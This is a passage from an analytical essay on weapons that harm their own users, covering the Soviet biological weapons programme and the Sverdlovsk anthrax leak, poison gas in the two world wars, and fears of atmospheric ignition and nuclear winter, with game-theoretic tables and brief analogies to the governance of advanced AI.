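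Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, besides a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a similar count of five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a notice from the Federation of American Scientists, calls the Soviet programme by far the largest of its kind ever undertaken. At least seven or eight of the plants were meant to start production if a major war with the United States approached. Within a year of the order, they could together have begun making agents by the thousands of tons, whereas the American stock in 1969 was measured in pounds.

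By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents with delivery systems. The stocks still consisted of unmodified natural strains, so genetic engineering had not yet changed what the Soviet armed forces could have used.

Much less is known about what the Soviet military would have used the weapons for. The military archives remain closed, and the civilian scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had no access to war plans and could only repeat what military colleagues had told them. They said the weapons were for strategic attack and for the enemy's rear areas, such as ports and airfields. After a nuclear exchange, smallpox or plague might kill surviving Americans and slow the country's recovery. Diseases of livestock and crops might also be used in a longer war. Many of the scientists named China as the target because of its huge population.

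The part about America fits poorly with the Soviet equipment. Leitenberg reports that the Soviet forces had spray tanks and bomblets for medium bombers. These bombers could reach Europe and China, but not the continental United States apart from Alaska. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies correctly suspected that spores had leaked from a local plant where the army was producing them for weapons.

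At least 66 people died, according to American and Russian researchers led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who investigated on the spot after the Soviet Union collapsed. The security police had reportedly taken the hospital records, so the group worked from an official list of the dead, gravestones, and interviews with survivors and relatives. They then plotted where each victim had been in the daytime. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military compound, and sheep and cows had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced. Notes and tissue that local pathologists had kept from their autopsies also pointed to inhaled anthrax. The toll is a minimum because some cases may have left no trace.

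Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the outbreak came from an accident at a military laboratory, the Jamestown Foundation noted in 1998. The authorities had long since closed the production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. They had also relocated an institute after an earlier accident. In 1937 a scientist carried plague from his institute to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died, and the Kremlin sent the institute to an island in a lake. In the early 1970s, smallpox virus from an open-air test in the Aral Sea infected a scientist on a research ship and killed several people in the ship's home port.

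These deaths are a clear case of private harm, because a weapons programme killed citizens of the country that ran it. But 66 deaths, however terrible, matter little to a government planning for nuclear war. In the payoff table, Sverdlovsk probably raised *h* above zero without bringing it near a threshold. The people in charge were satisfied with moving the factory.

### The admission, and what Washington did

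In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's main laboratories, defected to Britain. The British and American governments protested to Moscow in March 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen further times by July 1991 that their leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Politburo papers show that he knew of it.

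Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the convention, and that it had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it. In September, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to open its military biological sites to visitors, but the talks on how to do so petered out by 1996. American and European money did convert the Biopreparat plants to civilian work. Since Vladimir Putin took office, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

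None of the histories reports that the United States resumed making biological weapons when it learned of this. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found an American offensive programme between 1971 and 1992, though no agency had a stronger motive to look. Meanwhile, Congress was tightening the American ban. On 1 May 1990, weeks after the protest to Moscow, a House subcommittee heard evidence on a bill to write the convention's prohibitions into domestic law, and the president signed the bill that month.

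Meselson testified in the House Judiciary Committee's *Biological Weapons Act of 1989; Inter-American Convention on International Commercial Arbitration* (1990) that, to the best of his knowledge, no nation had a stockpile. Officials in Washington knew by then that this was wrong. Meselson was an outside expert who had followed the subject for decades, so his not knowing suggests that secrecy protected the programme well.

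This is stronger evidence of unconditional restraint than anything in the 1969 papers. Nixon only suspected a Soviet programme when he made his decision. His successors kept to it through a decade of suspicion after Sverdlovsk, and then after a defector had described the programme. The convention would have let them withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had put the country's supreme interests at risk. They used what they knew to press the Soviet Union to close the programme, not to justify an arsenal of their own. Restraint was easier after 1989, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and the United States was far stronger in most other respects. The 1980s, when the rivalry was still severe, are a better test, although officials could then tell themselves that the evidence was incomplete.

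### Why Moscow thought the weapon worth having

Differences in military planning explain some of it. Zilinskas describes a General Staff that believed it was behind the United States in strategic weapons and feared a land war along the 4,300-kilometre border with China, where nuclear weapons might be inefficient and politically risky. American planners faced no such border. But these scenarios come from people who never saw the plans, and some may be justifications made up later. It is also hard to attribute the expansion to military need when the command had been thinking of closing the programme in the late 1960s, when clashes on the Chinese border were already under way.

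There is better evidence that the Soviets disbelieved Nixon's announcement. Soviet scientists told interviewers that the KGB had briefed all of them that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. The Soviet health minister led a delegation through former American weapons facilities in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. American agencies had encouraged the suspicion. The FBI and the army had been feeding Moscow false information about American research since 1965, and after November 1969 a double agent passed on claims that a covert weapons programme continued. The National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

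Specialists disagree about how much damage this did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas as saying the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true if the false reports influenced the amount of anthrax but not the programme as a whole.

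If disbelief had been the main cause, the game would have been a stag hunt that failed for lack of trust, and better information should have ended it. General Danilevich, a senior planner, recalled that the Soviet military did match whatever chemical weapons the Americans had, even though it considered them secondary. But a government that was only matching would have had no reason to continue for twenty years without finding an American programme to match. Zilinskas also thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known there was no such programme. He adds that military intelligence often gave the General Staff exaggerated figures on American strength, which the General Staff passed to the Politburo to secure funds. Some political leaders may therefore have sincerely believed in an American programme, but the intelligence chiefs seem more likely to have found the claim useful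 than to have believed it.

A third explanation is that Soviet planners believed they could control the weapons. Many biological agents do not spread from person to person. Meselson called it a misconception that the agents developed earlier were bound to cause contagion beyond the target, and gave tularemia and Venezuelan equine encephalomyelitis, both of which the United States had stocked, as counterexamples. The Soviet choices that Zilinskas reconstructs fit this explanation. Planners could aim contagious smallpox at distant North America, and the Soviet population was almost fully vaccinated against it. Against neighbouring China it made more sense to use Marburg virus, which he classes as non-contagious (in fact it can pass between people through body fluids). However, nobody has found a document in which Soviet leaders weighed the danger to their own side. Some of the research also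 counts against this explanation, because a plague bacterium resistant to common antibiotics would be resistant in Soviet hospitals too.

The best-supported explanation is institutional interest. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist who rose quickly in the Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party, saw that Soviet biology was far behind the West's. In about 1970 he argued to the leadership that the country needed the new genetic techniques for weapons. He is supposed to have said that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The line may be apocryphal, but former colleagues told interviewers that he had little interest in weapons as such and wanted the money and influence. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing programme, needed a reason to save it. Leonid Brezhnev left military matters to the armed forces. American biologists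 had less need of a weapon to get money. The Soviet biologist Aleksandr Baev recalled hearing at the time that Congress had granted geneticists 10 million dollars from the 1971 budget.

This account is also biased, since it comes largely from scientists, who might be expected to remember a scientist as the driving force. But unlike the others, it explains how the programme survived two leaders who were asked to close it. Yeltsin appears to have thought a decree would be enough, but the officers who had run the programme for decades kept their posts and kept the military institutes closed to outsiders.

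### Two games over one weapon

The American and Soviet choices can go into one table, where 4 is a country's best result and 1 its worst. The American numbers are those of the majority in 1969. Moscow's behaviour shows only that it preferred to build the weapons whether the United States gave them up or kept them. The rest of the Soviet ranking is a guess.

| | Soviet Union forgoes | Soviet Union builds |
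|---|---|---|
| **United States forgoes** | US 4, Soviet 3 | US 2, Soviet 4 |
| **United States keeps** | US 3, Soviet 1 | US 1, Soviet 2 |

Washington did better by forgoing the weapons whatever Moscow did, and Moscow did better by building them whatever Washington did. The only equilibrium is therefore the top right-hand cell, where the two countries ended up. Washington had the preferences of a harmony game and Moscow those of a prisoner's dilemma, although the bacteria and viruses were much the same. American restraint may even have made building more attractive to Moscow. Zilinskas thinks that Moscow counted on surprise, using weapons that other countries could not defend against because they did not know of them, and a rival that has stopped looking for such weapons is easier to surprise.

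So a weapon is self-harming only relative to what a government believes about it and what else it has. American officials saw almost no use for biological weapons. The Soviet leadership, with the same facts of biology before it and worse accidents behind it, was persuaded that genetic engineering would make the weapons powerful. Meselson told Congress in 1990 that nobody had even proposed a realistic new agent with fundamentally different military properties. (Governments may differ as widely about whether anyone can control an advanced AI.)

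The table also shows a gap in Iklé's case for doing without inspections. Verification did not affect Washington's choice, but it could have affected Moscow's. If inspectors had been likely to find a Soviet programme, and the consequences of discovery had been serious enough, Moscow might have chosen to forgo the weapons, which would have improved the US outcome from 2 to 4. Even a state that would restrain itself without a treaty gains from one that restrains others.

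The Soviet Union probably would not have accepted such inspectors in 1972, given how Russia treated the visits it promised in 1992. Inspections might not have worked either. Members began negotiating a binding protocol in the mid-1990s, but the United States turned against the draft in July 2001. *U.S. Official Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention Protocol* (International Information Programs, 2001) reports that Edward Lacey of the State Department called the convention "inherently difficult to verify" and said that the protocol would not help. Dando and Whitby (2024) write that a working group set up in 2022 may take up verification again, but they do not expect rapid progress. In 1972 the practical alternative was probably no treaty, and the United States gave up nothing by signing because it had already disarmed.

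### The five questions

1. **Whom does the weapon harm?** It harmed Soviet citizens, in Sverdlovsk and in the smaller outbreaks, so the private harm was real. The leaders who decided on the programme bore little of it and could hide the cause. An escape of a contagious agent would have been a shared harm, and nothing shows that they gave it much weight.

2. **Does the harm come from making, holding or using the weapon?** The deaths came from research, testing and production. American officials in 1969 had worried about use instead. Production plants kept in reserve for wartime reduced the danger of large stocks, though Sverdlovsk was producing in peacetime.

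3. **Can engineers remove the harm?** They could reduce it with vaccines, with agents that do not spread between people and by moving the work to remote places. Genetic engineering was meant to make the weapons more useful, and strains that defeat drugs and vaccines are also more dangerous to the people who handle them.

4. **Does the state have a substitute?** The Soviet Union had the same two as the United States, nuclear and chemical weapons, and in the late 1960s many of its officers thought them sufficient. The difference was partly that planners could imagine a use against China for which nuclear weapons seemed a poor fit. Soviet biologists also had no equally good way to raise money.

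5. **Does a second builder add to the danger?** As in the American case, each programme adds its own risk. Anthrax in the Urals made no difference to Americans, but an escaped strain of engineered smallpox could have reached them whether or not they had an arsenal.

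## Poison gas in two world wars

No army used the Soviet biological weapons in battle, so we can only guess how dangerous they would have been to their user. Poison gas has a much fuller record. In the First World War, German and British troops choked on gas that their own armies had released. Engineers removed most of that danger within about two years, and the armies then used far more gas than before.

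### Loos, September 1915

Large-scale gas warfare began on 22 April 1915 near Ypres in Belgium, where German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let 150 tonnes of chlorine drift towards the French trenches. Chlorine makes the lungs fill with fluid until the victim suffocates. According to the Western Front Association's *Apparatus Of Gas Warfare*, the wind had to be strong enough to push the cloud along but light enough to keep it at a lethal concentration, one part in a thousand. The prevailing wind blew from the west, towards the German side, so the attackers waited weeks for it to turn. Meanwhile, shells hit some of their cylinders, and the escaping gas killed three men and injured 50.

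Cylinders were also attractive for legal reasons. In 1899 the main European powers had promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Schmidt (2017), in *Preparing for Poison Warfare*, writes that the German military considered gas from cylinders lawful. The 1899 promise thus favoured the method most likely to poison its user.

Britain retaliated with gas on 25 September at Loos, in northern France. Douglas Haig, who commanded the attacking army, had been sceptical about gas, but the government had ordered an attack over bad ground and he had too few guns and shells for it. A demonstration at Runcorn changed his mind. Jones (2015) recounts in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* that the chlorine drifted so well that bargemen on the Manchester ship canal shouted abuse. On the morning of the battle, Haig consulted a meteorologist, watched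 the smoke from an aide's cigarette and gave the order. The wind then seemed to change, but it was too late to stop the attack.

At Loos in 1915, British gas blew back into the British trenches in some places and hung in no man's land in others, where the infantry could not see through it. Further south it moved better and helped two divisions advance. The Germans had gas masks, and their machine-gunners had breathing apparatus. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* reports 5,100 cylinders, 140 tons of chlorine and 2,632 British gas casualties. The National Army Museum's *Battle of Loos* gives 2,600 casualties and says that very few of these men died. Jones gives seven reported British deaths from the gas and no German deaths, and he thinks two-thirds of the British cases were more terrified than badly hurt.

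The British Army had more than 50,000 casualties at Loos, so its own gas caused about one in twenty of them and hardly any of the deaths. German gas did more harm to German troops. On one occasion, Jones writes, it reached 1,450 of them and killed 138. Generals who lost tens of thousands of men in an ordinary offensive were unlikely to give up a weapon over self-inflicted losses of that size.

### Getting the wind out of the way

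After Loos the British almost never released gas just before an attack. Instead they used it to wear the enemy down in sectors where their own infantry was not about to advance. They also replaced the leaky pipe connections that had poisoned some of the men handling the cylinders. With the prevailing wind behind them, they later launched about 150 of the war's 220 cloud attacks.

Armies protected their own troops from drifting gas more thoroughly by carrying it to the enemy before releasing it. Germany and France fired gas shells in quantity from 1916. In September of that year Britain first used the Livens projector, a steel tube that soldiers dug into the ground at 45 degrees and fired electrically. Each tube threw a drum holding about 15 kilograms of gas up to a mile. Crews could fire hundreds at once, forming a dense cloud over the German trenches before the men there had their masks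 on. Wind still affected how long the cloud lasted, but armies no longer needed it to carry the gas across no man's land.

Protection improved as well. By early 1917 every British soldier at the front had a respirator with a filter box, which worked against British gas as well as German. But the Germans had good masks too. In the symbols from the American case, better delivery lowered the private harm *h* and raised the military worth *g*, while masks on the two sides lowered both *h* and *g*.

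The use of gas still grew. Schmidt estimates a total of 66 million gas shells for the whole war. By its end, a quarter of all artillery shells held chemical agents, according to the International Churchill Society (2022), and Jones puts the share at half in the German offensives of 1918. Yet Jones attributes only about 18,000 deaths to gas, under 0.2 per cent of battlefield deaths. Estimates of Russian losses vary widely, so the true number may be much higher.

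Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917. It is a liquid that burns skin and evaporates slowly, which created a new problem for its users, who could not safely cross the same ground soon after firing it. The Germans mostly solved this by firing it at the flanks and rear of the area they meant to attack, and later at the ground they were leaving. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led their gas programme, is said to have advised using mustard gas only if Germany was certain to win within a year, because the Allies would learn to make it and retaliate, and Germany could not replace enough contaminated uniforms. Germany used it anyway, and the Allies had their own within a year.

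In February 1918 the International Red Cross appealed for an end to gas warfare, but neither side was willing. The Allies were catching up in production and did not trust the Germans to keep an agreement. Both sides were acting like players in a prisoner's dilemma, which better methods of delivering gas had helped to create.

### Stocks that stayed in store

In the Second World War the main belligerents in Europe held large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield. The British Cabinet decided in 1938 to build up reserves for deterrence and retaliation (UnHerd, 2018), and by 1940 the government had handed out some 38 million gas masks. In October 1940 the Air Staff noted that the Chiefs of Staff wanted plans for "instant retaliation" if Germany used gas on Britain (Chiefs of Staff Committee, *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation*, 1940). Winston Churchill, the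 prime minister, later extended the threat to cover the Soviet Union. In April 1943, after hearing a rumour that the Germans planned to use gas on the Soviet front, he offered in a telegram to Stalin to repeat his declaration that Britain would retaliate immediately (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943).

British leaders were not sure that they would always wait to be attacked. In April 1940 staff officers doubted that the policy of using gas only in retaliation would last "when the gloves are really off", according to The Herald, a Glasgow newspaper. On 6 July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill wrote to General Ismay, his chief military assistant, that he might in several weeks ask him to "drench Germany with poison gas". The Joint Planning Staff studied the idea that month. A 1974 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online archive, summarises its answer: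 gas would bring an initial tactical advantage, but the planners still ruled it out. (They hinted that germ warfare might have advantages.)

### Why nobody used them

According to UnHerd, Britain never used its stocks because Germany never used its own, and "Deterrence worked." The wars of the 1930s support this. Italy reportedly used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan began using chemical weapons in China in 1937. Neither victim could reply in kind. The Allies knew about Japan's attacks but decided not to retaliate on China's behalf, so their threat of retaliation protected only themselves and the allies they chose to name.

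The low military value of gas explains the same cases almost as well. Jones thinks armies left gas alone because other weapons had become more effective. Gas does little to troops with masks but great harm to people without them, and Ethiopians and Chinese mostly had none. The countries able to retaliate were also the ones able to protect their soldiers, so it is hard to separate fear of retaliation from low military value. But the planners in 1944 did expect some advantage from gas, at least at first, so low military value cannot be the whole reason.

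The historian Edward Spiers (not the State Department official of 1969) has argued that "lack of preparedness was a principal reason" that gas was not used. Schmidt disagrees, arguing that the Allies came close to launching a full-scale chemical attack and that no shortage would have stopped them if the military situation had required it. He is more convincing about 1944 than about 1940, when Britain was still building up its stocks. The United States was not short of capacity. Mauroni writes that Franklin Roosevelt firmly opposed using gas except as a deterrent, while his administration oversaw the largest increase in chemical weapons production in American history.

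Roosevelt's attitude is good evidence for the last explanation, a norm against gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons but left governments free to develop and produce them (Maskell 2026, *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban*). French and British reservations narrowed it to a promise not to use them first. Britain, France and Germany all pledged to respect the Protocol in 1939, but none trusted the others to keep that pledge for long. Moral revulsion cannot have restrained the Nazi leadership, which murdered more than a million people with hydrogen cyanide. The Protocol may have helped modestly by marking a line that both sides could recognise, much like the tacit limits that Schelling later described.

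Fear of retaliation seems the most likely reason that leaders who were otherwise willing to use gas in the Second World War held back, and restraint was easier because they expected little advantage from gas. This judgement rests mainly on British evidence. German motives are harder to establish, especially because Germany had developed nerve agents far more poisonous than anything Britain had stockpiled.

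### Retaliation is a reason to keep the weapon

Retaliation is easy to confuse with self-harm because both hurt the state that used the weapon first, but retaliation depends on the rival's choice. If Germany had destroyed its gas in 1943, Britain would have lost any reason for restraint that came from fear of German gas, but not one that came from fear of its own.

Fear of one's own weapon is a reason to get rid of it, but a government that relies on the threat of retaliation has to keep a stock, train crews and persuade its rival that it would use the weapon. The restraint of 1939 to 1945 was therefore conditional and covered only use, and every major power in Europe went on making gas.

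Conditional restraint also weakens when a state expects its rival to have few later chances to punish it. In 1944, Allied planners worried that Germany might use gas in a last desperate attempt to hold its positions. It did not, even as its armies collapsed. Perhaps German leaders thought that Allied bombers could still inflict terrible retaliation within a few weeks, or that gas would not save them.

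In 1969 the United States renounced only the first use of chemical weapons and kept its stockpile to deter and retaliate. Unlike its restraint with biological weapons, its restraint with gas depended on what the Soviet Union did.

The danger at Loos came from a poor way of delivering the weapon. Once engineers fix a technical fault like this, the incentive to build the weapon returns. A state that renounced a weapon only because of such a fault would have to keep wondering whether its rival had fixed it. Whether losing control of an AI system is the same kind of fault is disputed.

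### The five questions

1. **Whom does the weapon harm?** It harmed the user's own soldiers when the wind was wrong. This was a private harm, but it fell on men in the trenches, and the commanders who ordered the attacks judged it bearable.

2. **Does the harm come from making, holding or using the weapon?** Most of it came from use, though cylinders in a front-line trench were a danger before anyone opened them. Stores at home carried some risk too, and in 1928 phosgene, another lung poison, escaped from a tank in Hamburg. None of this kept the powers from stockpiling gas in the 1930s.

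3. **Can engineers remove the harm?** They removed most of it. Shells and projectors took the gas past the user's own lines, and masks protected men from what drifted back. Mustard gas remained awkward for an army that wanted to advance.

4. **Does the state have a substitute?** Explosives did most of the same work. Haig turned to gas in 1915 partly because he was short of shells. In May 1942, when Churchill had promised to use gas if Hitler used it on the Soviet Union, one John Tinker wrote to recommend explosives instead, in a letter now at the Churchill Archives Centre (1942).

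5. **Does a second builder add to the danger?** A rival's stock did not make a state's own gas any more likely to blow back. It did make using gas first more dangerous, because the rival could reply, and for the same reason it made giving up one's own stock less attractive.

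## Atomic bombs: the fear of igniting the air, and nuclear winter

Poison gas killed only a small share of the soldiers who released it. Scientists have twice argued that a nuclear weapon could destroy the country that used it. In 1942 some of the physicists designing the atomic bomb worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. In the 1980s climate scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could block the sunlight and starve an attacker along with its victim. Governments built the weapons and kept them anyway. Physicists soon had good reasons to dismiss the fear of ignition, but scientists still debate nuclear winter.

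### The worry of 1942

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. Fusion releases energy by joining light ones, but it needs enormous temperatures because nuclei repel each other. In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The next summer Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, met with a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among them.

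In a 1991 interview with John Horgan, whose transcript appears in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled Teller asking what an atomic bomb would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei might collide, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. They talked beside a lake in Michigan, in the summer of 1942 according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Philip Ball's Nautilus article, *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, dates the meeting to July 1943, which is hard to reconcile with Bethe's account.

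Meanwhile, Bethe checked whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was quickly convinced, as was Oppenheimer when he came back. He said Compton never saw the calculations.

### Gains and losses in a ball of hot air

A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Fragments from each fusion supply the gain by striking nearby nuclei and keeping them hot. Some of that energy passes to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to X-rays, so this energy escapes. The "safety factor" is the ratio of the loss to the gain, and the reaction dies out as long as this ratio stays above 1.

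Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, as Los Alamos report LA-602. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that any collision hard enough to bring two nuclei into contact would fuse them, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any likely reaction would. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the energy gained from fusion at every temperature.

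The margin shrank as the air got hotter, from enormous at low temperatures to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. The three authors called this the only disquieting feature of their result. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, so the margin was thin only at temperatures more than ten thousand times higher than a bomb produces.

A bomb also could not heat enough air. A fusion fragment travels about 57 metres before it gives up its energy, so a ball of air of roughly that radius would have to be hot throughout. The paper estimated that heating it to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of material if all the energy went into the air, and that at most 1 per cent of the energy would do so. The first test bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium. If a reaction did start and grow, the X-rays would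 begin to collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

Igniting the sea seemed even less likely than igniting the air. In an article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (2020) explains that ordinary hydrogen fuses so slowly that even at 20 million degrees a star would take several billion years to use it up. He estimates that this is at least 10<sup>17</sup> times too slow for an explosion.

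LA-602 ends less confidently than it begins. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that the report left a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because its argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In the early 1950s the Oak Ridge laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. Alexander Zucker, a physicist who used it, recalled that nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the data. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

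Wiescher and Langanke hold that nobody could call ignition impossible before such measurements, while Bethe always insisted that it was impossible. Bethe seems to have the stronger case, because the calculation had already assumed a fusion rate near the top of the plausible range, and a measurement was unlikely to show a higher one. The remaining risk in July 1945 was that the physicists had made a mistake, which they could not rule out from their own equations.

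### Where three in a million comes from

Popular accounts often add that Compton would accept a risk of up to three in a million that the bomb would end the world. The number goes back to a single 1959 article in The American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passages. Buck quotes Compton directly as preferring "the slavery of the Nazis" to a chance of ending mankind, but she gives the number in her own words. According to her, Compton would not have gone ahead if calculation had shown the chances to be more than "approximately three in one million", but it "proved the figures slightly less".

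In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure of three in a million in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as if it were a calculated risk. Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The number has since changed in retelling, and an addendum to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million, nine times smaller.

The physicists almost certainly never calculated a risk just under the limit. Kent finds nothing in LA-602 that resembles a probability or could be used to derive one. In 2000 he asked Bethe, through an intermediary, about Compton's figure. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

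It is harder to know whether Compton ever set such a limit. Kent infers that Compton did tell Buck so, because he never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. The inference is reasonable but not strong, since Compton died in 1962 and, by Kent's own account, the article caused no controversy that would have forced him to respond. Bethe believed that Buck had misunderstood Compton. Ball points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. The memoir says, without giving odds, that the bombs must never be made unless the calculations showed firmly that they could not explode the air or the sea. Compton may well have mentioned three in a million to Buck in 1959, but there is no good evidence that he used the number during the war.

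Although the number was produced afterwards, it is a rare statement of how much risk of killing everyone a weapon builder thought acceptable. AI developers now face a similar question. Kent judges such limits by multiplying the probability by the lives at stake. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war killed on an average day. Someone who counted only living people and feared a Nazi bomb could accept that. But Kent also counts future generations, which he puts very roughly at 10<sup>17</sup> lives, and this raises the expected deaths to 300 billion. He argues that matching British rules on radioactive waste would require a limit far below 10<sup>-15</sup> a year, even without counting future people.

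The people building the bomb chose the limit, whatever it was, and judged for themselves whether they had met it. They were lucky that physics they already understood could answer the question clearly.

### The same air for both sides

Ignition would have been an unusually pure case of shared harm, because a German bomb would have been as likely to ignite the air as an American one. Suppose physicists had found a one-in-ten chance of ignition. If Germany held back, the United States could have avoided that risk by holding back too. If Germany went ahead, American restraint would not have made anyone safer, and it would have left Hitler with the only bomb if the air did not ignite. This is a stag hunt, and it would have become harmony only if ignition was practically certain.

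Compton's line about Nazi slavery does not account for this, because accepting defeat would not have saved mankind from a German test. If the American government had really believed that a bomb would ignite the air, it would have had a strong reason to send its calculations to Berlin.

German leaders had heard of a similar danger. Inside Science quotes the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end and got no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. But Germany gave the bomb low priority because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war.

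### Soot, cold and hunger

According to *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, a nuclear warhead mainly damages the adversary, and the owner's risk comes from the adversary's response. Nuclear winter, if it is real, is an exception, because it would harm the owner even if the adversary never fired back.

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across many square kilometres. If they burn fiercely enough, the rising air carries black soot to heights of ten kilometres or more. Sunlight warms the soot, which makes it rise further into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. It spreads around the hemisphere within weeks and stays for years. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so temperatures and rainfall drop and the growing season shortens. Owen Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first well-known calculation of this effect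 in 1983.

The climate scientist Alan Robock and two colleagues estimated in 2007 that 150 million tonnes of soot, from a war fought with most of the American and Russian arsenals, would cool the world by an average of 7 to 8 °C for several years. That is more than the world cooled in the last ice age. In a 2012 article, "Self-assured destruction", Robock and Toon wrote that an attack by the United States or Russia could be suicidal even with the arsenals that the New START treaty then allowed, because the attacker's own harvests would fail whether or not the other side retaliated.

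Lili Xia, Robock, Toon and others produced the most widely cited famine estimates in 2022. They put the output of climate models through models of crops and fisheries, and then counted how many people the remaining food could not support at the end of the second year. Three of their cases were:

| Weapons used | Soot | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons (India and Pakistan) | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
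| 250 of 100 kilotons (India and Pakistan) | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons (United States, Russia and allies) | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures assume that countries stop trading food, and they vary with how much animal feed people eat instead of giving it to livestock. Governments could save many lives by planning for such a famine. But the northern countries that own most of the weapons would lose the largest share of their crops, so a country that used them would probably suffer heavy harm itself.

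### How much soot would rise

The nuclear winter argument depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. To estimate this, modellers multiply the fuel in each square metre of city by the share that burns, the share of burned fuel that becomes soot, and the share of soot that rises too high for rain to wash out. An error in any of these factors carries through to the predicted famine.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modelled the smaller war between India and Pakistan, simulating the fires as well as the climate. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove, and the climate hardly changed. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the group had based its city on a thinly built American suburb, with too little fuel, and had stopped the fire simulation too early. Two years later Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory found that the effect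 on climate did depend on the amount of fuel. Rain removed the smoke when there was little fuel, but when there was a lot, the soot rose and caused serious cooling.

Smoke from the 2017 wildfires in British Columbia rose from 12 to 23 kilometres in about two months as the sun heated its soot. The theory of nuclear winter requires this self-lifting, but the wildfires don't show how much soot a burning city would send up. The 1991 oil fires in Kuwait give reason for caution about the theory, because Sagan had feared that their smoke would reach the stratosphere and nearly all of it stayed below.

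A large war that burned hundreds of dense cities would probably cause a severe global famine, though the famine's size is very uncertain. The evidence on whether a small war would do the same is more evenly balanced. An attack on missile silos in open country would make much less soot than an attack on cities, so a planner who wanted a first strike could claim to avoid the problem by not targeting cities. But that claim is hard to rely on because many bases and command posts are close to cities.

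### Why the arsenals survived

Nuclear winter would come from using nuclear weapons, but their owners value them mostly for holding them and threatening to use them. A government can accept every figure in the table above and still want the weapons, because it expects never to fire them. If creating the weapon were enough to start the harm, a government could not separate that harm from the value of having the weapon. In 1985 the US Defense Department, under Caspar Weinberger, told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence.

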